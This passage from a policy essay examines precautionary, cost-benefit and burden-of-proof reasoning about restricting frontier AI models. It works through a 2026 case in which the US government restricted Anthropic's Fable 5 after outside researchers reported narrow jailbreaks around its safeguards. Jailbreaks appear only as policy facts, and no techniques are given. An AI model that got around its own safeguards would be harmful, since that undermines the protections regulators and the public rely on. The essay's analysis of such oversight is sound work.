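Manson objects that the remedy could also lead to catastrophe. In his example, which Rendall relays, cuts in greenhouse gas emissions cause a worldwide depression, militarist regimes come to power, and they start a global nuclear war. This is very unlikely, but the catastrophe principle does not allow anyone to dismiss a catastrophe for being unlikely.

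Similarly, a government might withdraw a frontier model that is good at finding software flaws, and a flaw in a missile warning system might then go unnoticed and cause a false alarm that starts a war. If that is possible, the principle forbids withdrawing the model, but it also forbids leaving the model available.

Critics of Pascal make the same argument in their "many gods" objection. Turner and Hartzell write that, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who proportion their beliefs to the evidence and punishes those who believe in order to avoid future harm. Rendall adds that the true god might be Odin, who could be jealous enough to keep a special part of hell for believers in Jehovah. Belief, like disbelief, may therefore lead to infinite punishment.

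The problem comes from the infinities in the table. If *q* is the probability that restricting the model causes a catastrophe, the expected loss from restriction is *q* times infinity, which is also infinite. Neither product is larger than the other, even if *p* is a million times larger than *q*. Rendall quotes the philosopher Alan Hájek, who observed that even ignoring the wager and going to eat a hamburger has infinite expected value, because there is some chance that the person will end up believing in God anyway.

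A defender might reply that the principle should apply only when the remedy cannot itself cause a catastrophe. *Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay on Manson's article, explains that this fails because nobody can rule out a catastrophic remedy if every imaginable outcome has some probability. The amended principle would therefore never apply.

A rule that Martin Peterson proposed in 2003, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, has a similar problem. It requires decision makers to reject any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed level. If every option carries such a probability, the rule excludes them all.

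The objection seems decisive against the strict principle but is much weaker against precaution in general, because it works only if we have to take every possibility equally seriously.

### Repairs to the principle

One way to repair this view is to require a plausible mechanism. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) quotes a version that calls for phasing out or significantly restricting an activity if "a scientifically plausible mechanism exists" by which it can lead to catastrophe. Plausibility differs from probability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik holds that scientific arguments can make a threat plausible even if we think it almost impossible.

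Rendall uses a similar test to answer Manson's example. Scientists have a well-developed theory of how greenhouse gases could cause a disaster, and evidence that higher concentrations are more dangerous than lower ones. They have no comparable theory or evidence that cutting emissions could lead to nuclear war.

Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* applies this repair to AI. It accepts Pascal's idea that "any probability of infinite losses will always outweigh any possible finite gains", but only for threats above a threshold of plausibility. The fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, will create a black hole that swallows the Earth may fall below the threshold, while the danger from AI could lie above it. On this reasoning, we must assign infinitely negative value to any plausible threat and act against it.

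The mechanism test keeps the catastrophe principle largely intact, because once a threat passes the test, neither its probability nor the benefits of the activity matter. However, the test only helps when there is a plausible mechanism for catastrophe on one side, and with frontier models there may be one both for restricting a model and for leaving it available. Attackers could use an available model to find flaws in critical software, but if the model is restricted, defenders might fail to repair those flaws before attackers find them with another model. If both choices could plausibly end in catastrophe, Manson's contradiction returns.

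Daniel Steel, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also summarises, deals with this by requiring that a version of the rule not recommend against its own precaution. He would choose the least demanding knowledge condition, or standard of evidence, that achieves this. A government would raise that standard until the danger of restricting the model no longer met it but the danger of the model still did. This seems reasonable when the evidence for one danger is clearly better. But the government is then comparing the two dangers, which the original principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

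Raising the standard also has a drawback, which Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem. Nobody can say exactly how much evidence turns a worry into a threat. If the standard is too high, the rule stops applying when the science is uncertain, which is when people wanted a precautionary rule to apply.

In *From 'the' Precautionary Principle to Precautionary Principles* (2013), Lauren Hartzell-Nichols responds to such difficulties by arguing for distinct principles of limited scope instead of a single one. Her principle for catastrophic harm has eight conditions, which cover what counts as a catastrophe, what decision makers must know, and which precautions are appropriate. Under these conditions, a bare possibility of catastrophe is not reason enough to act, so her principle drops the part that Manson attacked.

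Another repair is to set a minimum probability and ignore any catastrophe less likely than that. Boyer-Kassem notes that regulatory agencies use such cut-offs, and that without one any far-fetched outcome might call for precaution. With a cut-off of one in a million, a government could ignore the story about the missile warning system and still act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic. Catastrophes above the cut-off would still override all benefits, so this repair also keeps part of the principle, but officials would once again have to estimate probabilities.

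A cut-off also fits badly with the argument from ruin. If a regulator ignored any risk below 0.1 percent, a thousand releases with a risk of 0.09 percent each would all pass. Together they would carry a 59 percent chance of ruin, assuming the risks were independent. The regulator could instead limit the total risk from all releases, but would then have to decide how to divide that limit among developers.

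Rendall's own solution is to drop the assumption that the loss is infinite. He argues that human extinction would be far worse than any disaster in recorded history, but that the loss would still be finite. Probabilities then matter again, and if acting and not acting could both end in disaster, we can choose whichever has the smaller expected loss.

On this view, even an unlikely danger can still decide whether to restrict a model. Rendall imagines a homeowner with two advisers, one who puts the yearly chance of fire at 1 in 10,000 and one who puts it at 1 in 1,000. The homeowner thinks the first is 60 percent likely to be right. Extra insurance costs $200 a year and would be worth $500,000 after a fire, so it is worth $50 a year if the first adviser is right and $500 if the second is. Weighted by the advisers' credibility, its value is 0.6 × $50 + 0.4 × $500 = $230 a year, which is more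 than it costs, so the homeowner should buy it. Similarly, a government could trust its own reviewers more than an outside company and still be right to act on the company's warning.

This replaces the catastrophe principle, under which the cost of the remedy never matters. If the insurance cost $250, the homeowner should not buy it. Rendall still wants to rule out a small number of apocalyptic gambles without a calculation each time, so that nobody takes them lightly. But he justifies the ban by its expected results, and it would be unjustified if those results were bad.

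Peterson also argued that comparative rules are incoherent, but for different reasons from Manson's. He considered a rule for choosing between two acts that could each have an equally bad fatal outcome. Under this rule, we should prefer the act less likely to have that outcome, provided that the risk is not negligible and the difference in likelihood is large enough. Peterson proved that this rule conflicts with a set of conditions on rational choice, including the condition that some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome can exactly offset a shift from better to worse non-fatal outcomes.

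Boyer-Kassem replies that people who favour precaution have no reason to accept this condition, because they think ordinary benefits cannot compensate for fatal outcomes. He adds that Peterson's proof assumes the decision maker can list every possible outcome. Regulators often cannot do this. For example, they did not foresee that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer. These are good replies to Peterson, but they do not help the strict catastrophe principle, because Manson's objection to it does not depend on the conditions Boyer-Kassem rejects.

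### What the principle implies for approved products

Under the strict principle, no test result could justify releasing a model. Suppose reviewers begin with a 1 percent probability that a model is catastrophically dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model would pass their tests one time in ten, and a safe model would always pass. If the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous falls to (0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99), or about 0.1 percent. The reviewers have learned a lot, since the danger is now about a tenth as likely. But a catastrophe is still possible, and better tests would only lower its probability, not eliminate it. The principle would therefore require the government to treat the approved model exactly as it treats an untested one.

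Under the strict principle, new evidence of danger would also be irrelevant. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5 might have narrow jailbreaks. If those could possibly lead to a catastrophe, the government had as much reason to withdraw the model on June 9 as on June 12. It also had no reason to let the model return on July 1, because the new classifier did not make a catastrophe impossible. The principle is an argument against ever approving such a model, so it cannot explain why a government would approve one, restrict it later and then lift the restriction.

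Taleb and colleagues come close to accepting that tests are useless against ruin. They hold that in some complex systems, controlled experiments cannot cover all the possible consequences, so assurances of safety are not reliable enough. Yet they ask the proponent of a risky activity to show its safety with "scientific near-certainty", a standard that evidence could in principle meet. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that any non-zero probability of ruin outweighs every benefit, since near-certainty leaves a small probability of ruin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states more clearly that reversing the burden of proof requires the proponent to prove safety only to a certain threshold, and calls it a misconception that absolute certainty is required.

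If the policy sets a risk threshold, approval can affect whether a model is restricted. Suppose a government permitted only models with less than a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The model in the example would fail before testing, when its estimated risk was 1 percent, and qualify afterwards, when the estimate was 0.1 percent. A later jailbreak might raise the estimate above 0.5 percent again, and a new safeguard might then lower it.

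The plausible-mechanism version also needs at least a rough probability here. Showing that a model cannot help with some essential step in making a pathogen would rule out the mechanism, but reviewers can try only a limited number of prompts, so they can show only that the model is unlikely to help.

People who worry about AI do not have to rest their case on tiny probabilities. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* scorns both those who would stake everything on a one-in-a-sextillion chance of improving the future and those who use such examples to dismiss all work on existential risk. It also warns that the more speculative an intervention is, the more it will predictably fall short of its estimated value. That warning would apply to a restriction whose benefits depend on a long chain of guesses. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe from a model at several percent does not need the catastrophe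 principle, but does have to defend that estimate against the reviewers who cleared the model.

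## The view that restriction should scale with stakes and knowledge

Those who hold the second position want officials to weigh how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, how large the catastrophe would be, how much of the danger a restriction would remove, and what people would lose if the model were restricted. A several percent chance of catastrophe is therefore not enough on its own to decide what a government should do. Unlike the catastrophe principle, this approach needs probabilities, and much of the writing on it concerns what to do when nobody has good estimates.

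### Sunstein's two principles

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended two narrow versions of the precautionary principle in his 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, one for irreversible harm and one for catastrophe. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, count him among the principle's radical critics because in 2005 he proposed replacing it with ordinary risk management based on probabilities, costs and benefits. They say he gave the principle a role again in 2021, but the 2006 article had already done so.

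The version for irreversible harm borrows the idea of an option from finance. An investor may pay for the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today, because the investor will know more by then. Sunstein argues that a regulator who does not yet know how likely or how bad an irreversible harm is should likewise give something up to keep the power to prevent it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had worked out the logic in 1974 for the development of wild land. Because a government cannot get a valley back after building on it, it gains something by preserving the valley and keeping the choice to build open until it knows more. That gain is called option value.

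Sunstein did not think this always favours restriction. Keeping an option open can mean giving up more than the option is worth, and precautions can themselves cause irreversible losses. If a hospital's security staff lose access to a model for three weeks and attackers get in through a flaw the staff would otherwise have repaired, restoring access does not undo the break-in.

In his version for catastrophe, he offers three reasons to give special attention to worst cases. People often fail to grasp how large the expected loss from an unlikely catastrophe is. Politicians put off precautions that impose costs now but bring benefits much later. And officials sometimes face uncertainty in the strict sense, meaning they can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The first two reasons only call for correcting mistakes in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but the third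 could justify a different rule.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that a model has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*, and that a restriction would cost *C* and remove a share *r* of the risk. Without the restriction, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the total is *C* + (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L*. The restriction is worth having when the second figure is smaller, which happens when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. The break-even probability, at which the expected benefit of the restriction exactly equals its cost, is therefore

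*p** = *C* / (*r* × *L*)

The table gives the break-even probability for a restriction that costs $200 million.

| Possible loss | Restriction removes half the risk | Restriction removes a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 4% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 0.04% | 0.2% |

If the possible loss is a hundred times larger, a probability a hundred times smaller is enough to justify the same restriction. A restriction removes little of the risk, however, if attackers can get most of what they want from another model.

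Officials can use the formula without a precise value of *p*. If the break-even probability is 0.04 percent, an official who puts the danger at 1 percent and a colleague who puts it at 10 percent should both favour the restriction. Their disagreement would matter if the break-even probability were 4 percent, because then only the colleague should favour it.

The cost *C* is hard to estimate because it includes more than the work that customers cannot do during a suspension. Gans (2024), an economist's study of how fast society should adopt AI, cites research by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a court case raised the possibility of wider product liability. If sudden government orders discourage AI developers in the same way, *C* may be far larger than the value of the lost work, even for a short suspension. Some of that discouragement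 could be welcome, however, if it mostly affects the riskiest products.

A restriction can pass the break-even test and still be the wrong choice if another measure would have a lower total expected cost. If a possible loss is $10 billion and its probability is 5 percent, doing nothing has an expected cost of $500 million. A suspension that costs $200 million and halves the risk would lower the total to $450 million. An extra filter that costs $20 million and removes 30 percent of the risk would instead lower it to $370 million. The suspension costs $180 million more than the filter and removes a further 20 percent of the original risk, so it is the better choice only if the probability of the loss is above 9 percent. Officials who compare a suspension only with doing nothing will therefore suspend models too often.

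The formula does not protect against exaggerated inputs. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of frontier AI, examines what happens when a regulator dramatically overestimates the probability or severity of a catastrophe. An official who believes the possible loss is $1 trillion when it is really $10 billion will impose the $200 million suspension once the probability of catastrophe reaches 0.04 percent, when the threshold should be 4 percent. Publishing the estimates of *C*, *r* and *L* would at least let critics challenge any they think are wrong.

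Some philosophers object to the calculation itself because it adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar discuss an argument by Petrenko and McArthur that a risk is morally unacceptable when it falls on people who have not freely consented to it. On this view, playing Russian roulette on someone else's head is wrong even if the chance of killing them is one in many millions, and no matter how much anybody gains. A frontier model's customers choose to use it, but patients have no say when an attacker uses it to shut down their hospital. The objection is a good reason to give extra weight to harm to outsiders. As an absolute rule, however, it would forbid driving, which governments permit because they judge that its benefits justify some risk to pedestrians who have not consented.

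### How a review and a later warning change the estimate

A model's clearance by reviewers is evidence that it is safe. Probability theory gives a way to combine that evidence with a later report of a flaw, which counts against the model's safety.

Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of having a serious flaw before the review. The review catches 80 percent of such flaws and passes every model without one. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have a serious flaw, and 40 of those pass along with the 800 that have none. So 40 of the 840 approved models are flawed, and passing the review lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 20 percent to about 4.8 percent.

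In this example, an outside company then reports a way around the model's safeguards, and such a report is three times as likely if the model has the serious flaw as if it does not. After the model passed review, the odds of a flaw were 40 to 800, or 1 to 20. The report triples them to 3 to 20, a probability of 3/23, or about 13 percent. If nobody had reviewed the model, the odds would have started at 1 to 4 and risen to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 percent. The approval is therefore still substantial evidence against a serious flaw after the report, but it is no longer enough to decide the question.

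Much of the dispute of June 2026 can be put as a dispute about the number three.

| How much likelier the report is if the flaw exists | Chance of a serious flaw after the report |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 4.8% |
| 3 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 33% |

Anthropic argued in effect for the first row. If testers can find a narrow jailbreak in every frontier model, finding one in Fable 5 is almost no evidence that Fable 5 is unusually dangerous. The officials acted as if one of the lower rows applied. A neutral observer's choice of row could have depended on facts such as whether the technique worked on many kinds of request and whether the resulting code would have helped an attacker who already had other tools.

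Who makes the report also matters. Critics cited by Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar complain that companies have appealed to precaution to eliminate competitors who could not afford the procedures for proving a product harmless. A company with something to gain may report a flaw whether or not it is serious, so its warning is weaker evidence. Several warnings are not necessarily stronger evidence than one. Two independent reports, each three times as likely if the flaw exists as if it doesn't, would raise the chance that it exists to about 31 percent. But if the second company has only heard about the first company's finding, its report adds almost no evidence.

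These figures depend on the quality of the review. If it caught only 40 percent of serious flaws, a pass would lower the chance of one from 20 percent to 13 percent, and the same report would then raise it to 31 percent. How much real tests can detect therefore matters as much as the later report.

### What a pause is worth

A 13 percent chance of a serious flaw may justify a short restriction but not a permanent one. Suppose a flawed model would cause a $1 billion loss if it stayed available, which makes the expected loss $130 million. Withdrawing the model permanently would prevent the loss but forgo $200 million in benefits, while pausing it would cost $10 million. If the pause reveals whether the flaw exists, the government can then withdraw a flawed model or restore a sound one.

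| Choice | Cost if the flaw exists | Cost if it does not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model up | 1,000 | 0 | 130 |
| Withdraw it permanently | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Pause it and learn the truth | 210 | 10 | 36 |
| Pause it, learn nothing and restore it | 1,010 | 10 | 140 |

The pause that reveals the truth is by far the best choice, with an expected loss of 36: 10 from the pause itself and 26 from a 13 percent chance of losing another 200. Leaving the model up has an expected loss of 130. Acting on full knowledge would reduce that to 26, not counting the pause, so a pause that reveals the truth is worthwhile if the pause itself causes a loss of less than 104. This limit is the option value. A pause that reveals nothing has an expected loss of 140, which is worse than leaving the model up.

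Most pauses would fall between these extremes. If a pause has a probability *q* of revealing the truth, and the government restores the model when it learns nothing, the expected loss is 140 − 104*q*, which is below 130 whenever *q* is more than about 10 percent. On these numbers, even an investigation that will probably fail is worth a pause, because the pause does so little harm compared with the possible loss.

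Whether a pause is worthwhile also depends on how likely the investigation is to reveal the truth. If it were certain to, pausing would be better than leaving the model up whenever the chance of a flaw was above 1.25 percent. That chance was already 4.8 percent when the review ended, so the same reasoning would seem to justify pausing every model a government had just approved. But before anybody reports a flaw, testers have just finished looking and do not know where to look next. At 4.8 percent, the investigation needs about a 26 percent chance of success to be worth the pause. A specific report lowers the required chance to 10 percent, and it also improves the actual chance of success because testers then know what to examine. Together, these effects are a better reason for pausing a model after a bypass report than the rise in the probability of a flaw alone.

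Pauses can last a long time. If each fortnight costs 10 and the investigation is no closer to an answer after the twelfth, the government has spent 120 to avoid an expected loss of 130 and still faces the same choice as at the start. The example also assumes that no harm occurs during the pause and that the developer has not published the model's weights.

### The European Commission's criteria

The European Commission turned this kind of thinking into administrative guidance in 2000. It wanted to encourage precaution but stop governments from using it as disguised protectionism. According to EUR-Lex's summary, *The precautionary principle*, authorities may stop the distribution of a product, or order the withdrawal of one already on sale, when the scientific data do not permit a complete evaluation of the risk.

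The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) separates deciding whether to act from choosing a measure. Before acting, officials must identify a potentially dangerous effect and obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, and the risk must remain uncertain after that evaluation. They may act on the view of a minority of scientists, if credible and reputable. How much risk society should accept is then a political decision. Proper responses can include doing nothing, funding research or informing the public.

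If officials do act, five general criteria apply.

- Proportionality: the measure should fit the level of protection that the society has chosen and should not aim at zero risk. Officials should consider less restrictive alternatives that protect people equally well.
- Non-discrimination: officials should treat comparable situations alike unless they have objective grounds for a difference.
- Consistency: the measure should be similar in nature and scope to those already taken in equivalent areas where all the data are available.
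- Costs and benefits: officials should compare action with inaction in both the short and the long term, including non-economic considerations. Public health takes priority over economic interests.
- Review: officials should re-examine the measure as scientific knowledge develops.

The consistency criterion is the most surprising, because it limits how far uncertainty can justify stricter restrictions. If the authorities permit a well-understood product, they cannot ban a poorly understood one merely because it might be about as dangerous.

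Under the Commission's rule on duration, a measure has no fixed end date and may last as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk remains too high for society to accept. On its own, this rule could lead to indefinite bans, but the Commission also wants research to continue in the meantime. It cites the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which requires governments that act on insufficient evidence to seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable period. The Commission reads this to mean that governments should not be able to use tight budgets or political priorities to excuse long delays.

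The Commission's five criteria do not require a numerical probability. The Commission cites a dispute over growth hormones in which the World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled that a risk assessment need not be quantitative or establish a minimum degree of risk. The criteria are therefore compatible with the break-even formula but much looser. Two officials could apply all five conscientiously and reach opposite decisions, because the criteria include no rule for weighing one against another. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar conclude that efforts like the Commission's have barely made the precautionary principle easier to use or less ambiguous. They class the Commission's version as moderate because under it, possible severe harm is a reason for precaution but does not by itself justify every measure.

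European guidance gives a fair idea of what proportionate precaution would have looked like in June 2026, although it did not bind American officials and concentrates on health and the environment. The order against Fable 5 did badly on the criterion of review, because it ran until further notice and, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the danger. Its proportionality is harder to judge. The eventual remedy, a new classifier, was less restrictive than a shutdown. But Anthropic did not have that classifier on June 12, so a brief suspension while it built one could have been proportionate if the danger was real. On non-discrimination, an official said that rival models on the market were less capable, which is an objective reason for leaving them alone. The government then asked OpenAI to limit a model that it thought comparable to Mythos.

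The Commission's guidance fits frontier models least well on the burden of proof. Where the law requires approval before sale, as with medicines and pesticides, the legislature has already placed the burden of proving safety on the company. Elsewhere, users or authorities normally have to show that a product is dangerous. The Commission allows officials to shift that burden to the producer in a particular case, but not as a general rule. American frontier models fit neither arrangement well, because the government tests them but does not license them.

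### When nobody knows the probabilities

All the calculations so far used numbers that somebody had to supply. An official may reasonably object that a 20 percent prior for a new kind of technology is a guess, and that putting it into a formula does not make it more accurate.

One response is the maximin rule, which requires no probabilities and tells a decision maker to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein thought it could make sense for some catastrophic risks under true uncertainty. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), limited it to cases that meet three conditions he took from John Rawls: the decision makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.

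The pause example shows why such conditions are necessary. The largest possible loss is 1,000 if the model stays up and 210 with an informative pause, while permanent withdrawal always loses 200. Under maximin, permanent withdrawal is therefore the best choice, even though a pause would probably let everyone keep the model and would lose only 10 more if the flaw exists. Gardiner's second condition would rule out using maximin here, because people who depend on a model care a good deal about keeping it. For the same reason, it is doubtful that maximin applies to many useful models.

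Minimax regret also avoids probabilities but gives a more sensible answer. It compares each option with what would have been best in hindsight, and chooses the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. If the flaw exists, the best choice was immediate withdrawal, with a loss of 200, so leaving the model up brings a regret of 800 and pausing a regret of 10. If there is no flaw, the best choice was to do nothing, so withdrawal brings a regret of 200 and pausing again a regret of 10. The rule therefore favors the informative pause by a wide margin. An official who refuses to guess at probabilities can still defend a short pause if it is likely to provide useful information.

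The economist Martin Weitzman dealt with ignorance by keeping expected values and studying how very unlikely disasters affect them. The effect depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion, a 0.1 percent chance of losing $10 billion, a 0.01 percent chance of losing $100 billion, and so on. Each step adds $10 million to the expected loss, so if the steps never stop, the total has no limit. With a thinner tail, in which losses ten times larger are a hundred times rarer, the steps add $10 million, $1 million, $100,000 and so on, and the total never exceeds about $11.1 million.

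Weitzman's 2009 paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* argued that ignorance produces fat tails. If people knew exactly how variable the future was, a bell curve might describe it, and the chance of extreme outcomes would fall off very fast. But they have to estimate the variability from limited data, and allowing for errors in that estimate gives a distribution whose tail shrinks much more slowly. Weitzman combined this with the standard economic assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. In his model, as consumption falls towards zero, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability of such poverty declines. People would then give up an unlimited amount of what they have today for a little security in the worst futures, a result economists call the dismal theorem.

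William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough, people regard near-zero consumption as unboundedly bad, and society cannot learn about the danger and act in time. People do not behave as if the second condition were true, since they do not spend everything they have to avert tiny risks of extinction. Weitzman himself avoided an infinite answer by capping how bad the worst outcome could be, but the result then depends heavily on the cap chosen.

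The exchange is useful for frontier models, though neither economist was writing about them. Weitzman gives a good reason to distrust a low estimate of risk that rests on a short record, such as a year or two without a major AI-assisted attack. Nordhaus's last condition shows that worry should be greatest when a danger builds up unseen. A government is in a much better position if it can learn of the danger and switch off a hosted model in an evening.

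### What the impossibility results show

Many defenders of precaution want a rule between maximin and expected value. They would give catastrophe extra weight but still allow some ordinary benefits to compensate for some small increase in its likelihood. Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018) proves that two natural ways of doing this conflict with attractive conditions on rational choice.

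One way is to ignore small differences in catastrophic risk. This is essentially the comparative rule that Martin Peterson formulated and then criticised. Daniel Steel, who endorses the rule, rejected one premise of Peterson's proof, and Boyer-Kassem also objected to the proof. Stefánsson's own proof avoids objections of this kind by dropping one of Peterson's conditions and weakening another. Ignoring small differences can violate transitivity, the condition that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. Suppose a regulator ignores any difference in risk below 0.1 percentage points, and a developer proposes twenty successive updates to a model, each of which makes it more useful and adds 0.05 points of risk. The regulator prefers each version to the one before. But the final version carries one percentage point more risk than the original, which is too much to ignore, so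 the regulator also prefers the original to the final version.

The other way is to ignore catastrophic risk when it is below some threshold. This avoids the circle but violates what Stefánsson calls sub-alternative dominance, the condition that, roughly, a policy better in each separate area should be better overall. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 percent, and removing a cumbersome filter from either of two models creates a risk of 0.06 percent. Each risk is below the threshold, so a regulator judging the models separately would remove both filters, even though the combined risk of about 0.12 percent is high enough to justify keeping them. A regulator with such a threshold cannot safely judge models one at a time. It would have to make a joint evaluation of every model it will ever consider, which Stefánsson rightly says is not feasible.

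These results do not apply to plain expected-value reasoning, which has neither a zone of indifference nor a threshold. They also do not refute precaution. Stefánsson says a defender can either reject one of the conditions or decline to use the principle in such cases, and that Steel rejects a condition. But anyone who says that a government should "scale" its response and also be more cautious than expected value requires has to explain which condition they would reject.

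The proofs do not apply under complete ignorance, where a decision maker cannot say which of two outcomes is more likely. Stefánsson thinks people are almost never in that position. In his example, a government considering ways to reflect sunlight and cool the planet may have no exact probabilities but still have good reason to think this would make a climate disaster somewhat less likely. Similarly, an official with a credible bypass report may be unable to put a number on the chance of a disaster but still reasonably judge that it is higher than it was the day before. That judgment is enough to rule out treating every possibility alike, though it may not be enough to apply the break-even formula.

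### Whether waiting or use teaches more

The pause example depended entirely on what the government would learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report does not recommend particular policies. Its first edition, in 2025, noted that policymakers could partly avoid the dilemma by setting up measures that take effect when new evidence of risk appears, or by requiring developers to show evidence of safety before release. Both options fit the second position, but the dilemma alone does not determine how long to wait.

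In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) model the adoption of a technology, such as AI, that raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to cause a disaster. Society learns about the danger over time, and after a disaster some sectors may be unable to go back to the old technology. They conclude that society should adopt such a technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. Waiting gives society time to learn about the danger while few sectors depend on the technology.

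They find that a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly if the damage from a disaster would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity. Faster improvement raises the benefits, but it also raises what society stands to lose, and when the damage is large enough, the added losses outweigh the added benefits. They also find that firms adopt the technology inefficiently when they do not bear all of the social damage. A single rule for all sectors helps but generally does not fully correct this. For a frontier model, that favours limits on particular dangerous uses over one restriction on everything.

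Gans objects to the assumption about learning. He shows that the case for delay depends on how regulators find out about harms. If they learn mainly from real-world use, faster adoption generally reveals problems sooner, and the argument for it is stronger if society can reverse the adoption later. A pause would then be the uninformative kind, which cost 140 in the example.

The right model depends on the kind of harm. Gans's argument applies well to biased advice or a rise in petty fraud, which would show up gradually across many users and which a developer could correct before the total damage became large. It applies badly to an engineered pandemic, because society would learn of the danger by suffering it. Software attacks fall in between. The events of June 2026 give his argument limited support, since Amazon's warning came two days after Fable 5's release. But the warning came from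 researchers who set out to get round the safeguards, and a small group of such researchers could have looked for the same technique before launch.

A staged release is meant to show whether a model is flawed while limiting society's exposure to harm. Suppose that only use can reveal a flaw, and that a limited release forgoes benefits worth 9 while exposing society to a tenth of the possible loss. If the model is flawed, society loses 100 from the flaw and another 200 from withdrawing the model. The expected loss is 9 plus 13 percent of 300, or 48, which is far below the 130 expected from leaving the model fully available. This calculation assumes that a tenth of the exposure brings a tenth of the loss, but one malicious user may be enough for a catastrophe. Vetting can keep such people out, but the government will then learn little from the remaining careful users about what malicious ones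 would do.

Governments also have to allow for developers who learn more than they disclose. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo look for rules that give a regulator the best guaranteed result whatever the developer may be learning. This applies maximin reasoning to the regulator's uncertainty about the developer's information. Their rules resemble regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm can work fairly freely up to a hard quota. Below the quota, the regulator avoids distorting the firm's decisions, so a firm that discovers bad news will stop voluntarily. The quota protects against a firm that keeps finding just enough good news to continue when the regulator, given the same information, would want to stop. Without such a limit, the regulator's worst-case losses are unlimited. A cap on the number of users during a staged release would serve a similar purpose for a frontier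 model.

Newer work has shifted from adoption towards the pace of development. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) both draw on Acemoglu and Lensman and on Gans, and the second examines how to pace AI when nobody knows how productive safety work will be. The same uncertainty affects any pause after approval. If a few weeks of work can produce a reliable fix, a suspension offers protection in exchange for a short delay. But the fix may only block the one reported technique, in which case the government will restore the model knowing little more about its other weaknesses than when it ordered the suspension.

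## The view that a reviewed model stays available until harm is shown

People who hold the third position think that Fable 5 should have stayed available while Anthropic worked on a fix. In their view, the government should have to show that a model does harm before removing it once it has passed review. They argue that possible misuse is not enough, because people can misuse any capable tool, and the reviewers knew that when they cleared this one. Hardly anyone defends this position in full, but Anthropic, the economist Tyler Cowen and a large group of security professionals used parts of it to argue against the June order.

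### The burden of proof after a review

To pass review, a developer has to show that its model is safe enough. On this view, once the model has passed, anyone who wants it removed has to provide evidence of harm. Customers can then rely on the model, and officials cannot decide the same question twice on the same facts.

How much this matters depends on how strong the government's evidence has to be. In the earlier example of a reviewed model, the odds of a serious flaw were 1 to 20. If the government has to show that a flaw is more likely than not, it needs a report that is more than 20 times as likely with the flaw as without it. A report that is ten times as likely would raise the odds only to 1 to 2, so the model would stay available. An official using the break-even test might suspend the model at a probability far below 50% if the possible loss were large.

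A limited review gives the developer little support for arguing that its model should stay available. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute could not verify that the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. If the burden of proof still shifted to the government after such a review, the government would have to disprove a claim about the safeguards that nobody had established.

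American developers also have no official clearance to point to, because a White House official denied, in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), that the government gives permission for releases. A developer could reply that where the law requires no approval before sale, the authorities normally have to prove that a product is dangerous. But then an untested model would have the same protection as one that had passed review.

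The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* raises an objection specific to Fable 5. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was too great a cyber risk for public release. If users can easily get around Fable 5's safeguards, the model is dangerous by Anthropic's own assessment. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which David Sacks argued similarly. He called Fable "Mythos with guardrails" and held Anthropic responsible for patching any vulnerability, "big or small".

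This is a good reply, and it means officials need only show that somebody has got past the safeguards to the model's dangerous abilities, not that the underlying model is dangerous. But a small vulnerability may not allow that, so Sacks's "big or small" is too broad.

### Whether one narrow bypass would condemn every model

Anthropic argued on June 12 that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry, because all models have such weaknesses. Albergotti supports the premise, writing that every AI model so far has been jailbroken. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find even universal jailbreaks.

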